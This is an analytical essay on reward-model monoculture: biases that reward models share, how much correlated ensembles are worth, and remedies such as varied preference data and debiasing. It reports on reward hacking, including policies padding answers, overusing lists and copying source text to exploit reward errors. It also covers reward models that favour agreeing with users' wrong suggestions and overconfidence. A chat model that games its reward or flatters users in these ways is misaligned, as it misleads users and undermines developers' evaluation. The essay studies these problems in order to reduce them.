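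Some differences between reward models persist even when the training data is the same. Christian and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model with the same preference data and settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". With Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap much, and even then Qwen-based reward models differed from both. Neither leaning is an error, so developers who used different base models would at least offer users chat models with different values.

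Reward models sometimes also differ in biases that are clearly errors. Fein and colleagues had five reward models choose between a wrong answer and a right one on school mathematics problems, with the right answer either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates chat models, picked the right answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

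However, all five reward models were biased against hedging. They tended to score a wrong answer lower when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" than when it was stated flatly. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, they also favoured agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Some agreement between the models is unsurprising because three of the five are Skywork models with a common training pipeline, but the DeBERTa model has a different architecture and training.

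Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar mixture in social biases. Leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotypical sentences about gender and profession. In another test, which changed only the pronouns, the models differed in the direction of their gender bias. Choosing several models from the top of a leaderboard wouldn't remove the shared preference for gender and profession stereotypes. Across 24 models, a higher benchmark score correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but not with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

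Using several reward models therefore helps when their biases differ, as with length, but not when they share a bias, such as the dislike of hedging. If one developer uses the DeBERTa model and another uses a newer one, users can choose between a chat model that learned to pad its answers and one that learned to be too brief, and an average of the two reward models might favour neither padding nor brevity. But both chat models would learn to sound overconfident, and so would a chat model trained on the average.

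### What five reward models are worth

Five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number. At a correlation of 0.7, they are equivalent to 1.3. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could never raise these figures above 2 and about 1.4.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula that turns this into accuracy when errors are normally distributed. If each reward model orders 70% of pairs correctly, five independent ones together would order 88% correctly. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five would order 75% correctly, and adding more could not raise accuracy above 77%.

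Training makes this worse because it seeks out answers that the reward signal overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a limit on how much an ensemble overrates the answer it picks from $K$ candidates. Apart from an offset that is constant for each prompt, the expected amount is at most

$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

where $v$ measures the spread of the ensemble's average error (for normally distributed errors, it is the variance). Five members with a correlation of 0.5 reduce $v$ to 60% of a single model's, which lowers the limit by only 23%. Five independent members would lower it by 55%.

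In one test of real evaluators, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. That estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model is indistinguishable from an error that all four share.

More evidence comes from AI judges, which aren't scalar reward models but do the same job. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that on less than one item in the whole test.

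Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by giving five open models two styles of prompt each. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. But in a comparison with three much stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, they were right just 63% of the time, while the stronger judges were right 92% of the time. The stronger judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies made little difference, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three judges from Google. Mixing strong and weak judges did help, as adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

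Developers can't find errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble just by looking for answers on which the models disagree. Suppose every model scores answers with bullet points one point too high. The models would give the same scores if bullet points really made an answer one point better. Afrin and Shihab proved this in general, so detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a verified solution or a careful human judgement.

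### What ensembles have fixed in experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used synthetic preference labels and argued that ensembles of reward models effectively mitigate reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences for two of its three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion.

Researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each copy saw. From each copy they made five reward models by varying the seed of the final training. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices.

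This difference affected how well the ensembles worked. Summaries chosen by a single large reward model through best-of-N sampling beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble of five from different runs.

Some errors survived because every reward model in the ensemble made them. After reinforcement learning against the more diverse ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the preference data, and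 that all the reward models extrapolate to those answers in the same wrong way.

Their members differed only in random seeds and text samples, so public reward models with different base models and preference data might do better. But most of the later designs that need less compute make the members more alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including ensembles whose members share one network except for their final layers, and methods that average the weights of several reward models into one. The members usually start from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles built that way helped less.

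Two experiments from 2026 also found only partial protection. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training against several AI evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one. But accuracy on mathematics problems eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. Afrin and Shihab had ensembles choose among 32 answers from a very weak model. An ensemble of five chose a correct answer on about 3 more problems in every 100 than single evaluators did, and it overrated its choices much less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average at choosing correct answers.

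Combining downloaded reward models is also difficult because each one scores on its own scale. If three models' scores are centred on 0, 100 and 200, the median will almost always be the middle model's score, so the other two will rarely affect it. An average avoids this problem, but the model with the widest spread will have the most influence unless the developer rescales the scores. Having the models vote on which of two answers is better, and taking the majority, avoids both problems.

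### An ensemble as a monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan use ensembles to answer the objection that monoculture wastes information. In a polyculture, where each firm uses its own algorithm, the firms together have many independent estimates of each candidate, but each hiring decision uses only one or a few. A single algorithm could use them all. At worst it could reproduce the polyculture's decisions exactly, and it might do better by averaging the estimates.

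They checked this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the ordinary monoculture, all the firms used one noisy estimate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own, and in the ensemble monoculture, every firm used the average of these. Firms hired one after another in some versions and all at once in others. The average value of the people hired was always highest in the ensemble monoculture, slightly lower in the polyculture, and lower still in the ordinary monoculture.

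The argument applies well to the average quality of chat models. In the table at the start of this section, the majority vote cuts each chat model's failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. However, the simulation assumes that each firm's noise is independent. Hedden and Raghavan call this assumption implausible when other researchers make it. If the noise had a correlation of 0.5 between firms, averaging any number of estimates could reduce its standard deviation only from 0.5 to about 0.35.

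Average value also leaves out joint failures. Suppose each of the three reward models is wrong on 10% of prompts. All three misjudge the same 2%, and they err independently on the rest. If every developer uses the majority vote of the three, all the chat models fail on the same 3.9% of prompts. If each developer uses a different reward model, all three chat models fail together on 2.1%. Neither arrangement can get below 2%, because all three reward models are wrong on those prompts.

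Pooling works surprisingly well against serious accidental faults. The earlier example assumed twenty developers, a 5% chance that a reward model is faulty, and harm that grows with the square of the number of developers affected. The expected harm was 20 with one shared reward model and 1.95 with private ones. If all twenty developers instead share a majority vote of five independent reward models, the vote fails only when at least three of the five are faulty. The probability of that is about 0.12%, so the expected harm is 0.46.

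But suppose the 5% includes a 1% chance of a data fault that affects every reward model. The expected harm from the pooled ensemble then rises to 4.2, which is still less than the 5.4 from private reward models. The common fault accounts for 4.0 of the 4.2, and adding more reward models to the ensemble can't reduce that part. These figures also assume that nobody tampers with the ensemble itself, which would be a single target for an attacker.

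Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether anyone would build such an ensemble in practice, since someone would have to repeat the work of every independent developer. For reward models, some of that work is already public. Scoring each answer with five models still takes about five times as much compute as scoring it with one. And if every developer relied on the same ensemble, few would have a reason to train new reward models for it.

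### Remedies that change the data, the base model or the records

More varied preference data could reduce the errors that all reward models share. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which chatbot answers they preferred. They also collected answers from 21 language models to the same everyday prompts. The models' English answers consistently favoured secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

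People can't express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. When they instead asked one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", 60% did. Chat models learned a wider range of preferences from these sets than from answers sampled from 21 different models, so simply using more models was a poor way to get variety.

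Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries. They didn't test whether reward models trained on it make more independent errors. Anyone can download the dataset, and if every developer trained on all of it, it would itself become a shared component. If developers instead trained on preferences from different countries, the differences between their reward models would reflect real differences in what people prefer.

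Using a different base model costs less than collecting new data, but there are few to choose from. The ten leading reward models in the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues came from only two families, four from Gemma and six from Llama, so the effective number of families was 1.9. Malik and colleagues found that compatibility with the policy also matters, at least for reinforcement learning. Changing the base model may also remove fewer shared errors than expected, because accurate language models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different developers, as Kim and colleagues found.

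For some common biases, correcting the reward model directly works better than adding another. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal state on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and left their average RewardBench 2 accuracy at 70.1%. A publisher could make this correction once for everyone who later downloads the model. The method failed for deference to users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects, such as less agreement with right ones.

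Several other remedies depend on better records, though records alone wouldn't correct any errors. Christian and colleagues complained in 2025 that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to its cause. A useful provenance record would give the exact version of the reward model, its base model and preference data, and whether the developer used it for rewards, ranking or labels. A dataset of labelled answers would need the same record. Writing this down takes almost no effort at the time of training. Developers who want a different reward model could then check that it is different, and people could find the affected chat models after someone discovers a fault. The main obstacle is that companies may not want to reveal their methods.

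Developers could also measure joint failures before releasing a chat model, by giving it and several existing models the same prompts and counting those that all of them fail. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The set can't be too small, because joint failures may be rare. If all the models fail the same 2% of prompts, developers would find about 20 joint failures in 1,000 prompts, give or take four or five, but only about two in 100. Formal guarantees need far more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an ensemble's error with 80 pairs of answers and estimated that a useful result would take about 100,000.

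Getting trustworthy answers takes the most work, especially for advice and other open-ended prompts. But the developer learns which failures to fix first if it wants to stand out from its rivals.

### When one good reward model is enough

Independence between reward models has little value if the models are inaccurate. When Hossain and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a majority vote of the three strong but highly correlated judges was right 93.3% of the time. A vote of five weaker open models was right only 70.5% of the time, although their effective number was twice as high. On 300 pairs about safety, where the strong judges had little advantage, the three got 68.0% right and the five got 69.0%. A mixture of eleven strong and weak judges did best, with 71.3%, though differences this small could be due to chance.

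Reward models also differ widely in quality. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the DeBERTa model favoured agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion 63% of the time, compared with 24% for the best Skywork model. A small team that avoided Skywork for variety could easily end up with a worse model. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes depend on one algorithm. Likewise, auditors can examine one popular reward model much more thoroughly than twenty obscure ones.

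How much better the shared model has to be depends on what users do when an answer is bad. Suppose a shared reward model misjudges 5% of prompts, while three small teams could each build a private one that misjudges 30%, independently of the others. All three private models would be wrong together on only 2.7% of prompts, but users as a whole would be better off with them only if more than about 92% of users tried every chat model after a bad answer. If the private models also shared errors on 5% of prompts, the shared model would be better for everyone.

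If the teams could cut their error rate to 6%, the private models would be the better choice once about 17% of users tried the others. A team that can get this close to the shared model's error rate may help users more by training its own model, preferably on different preference data.
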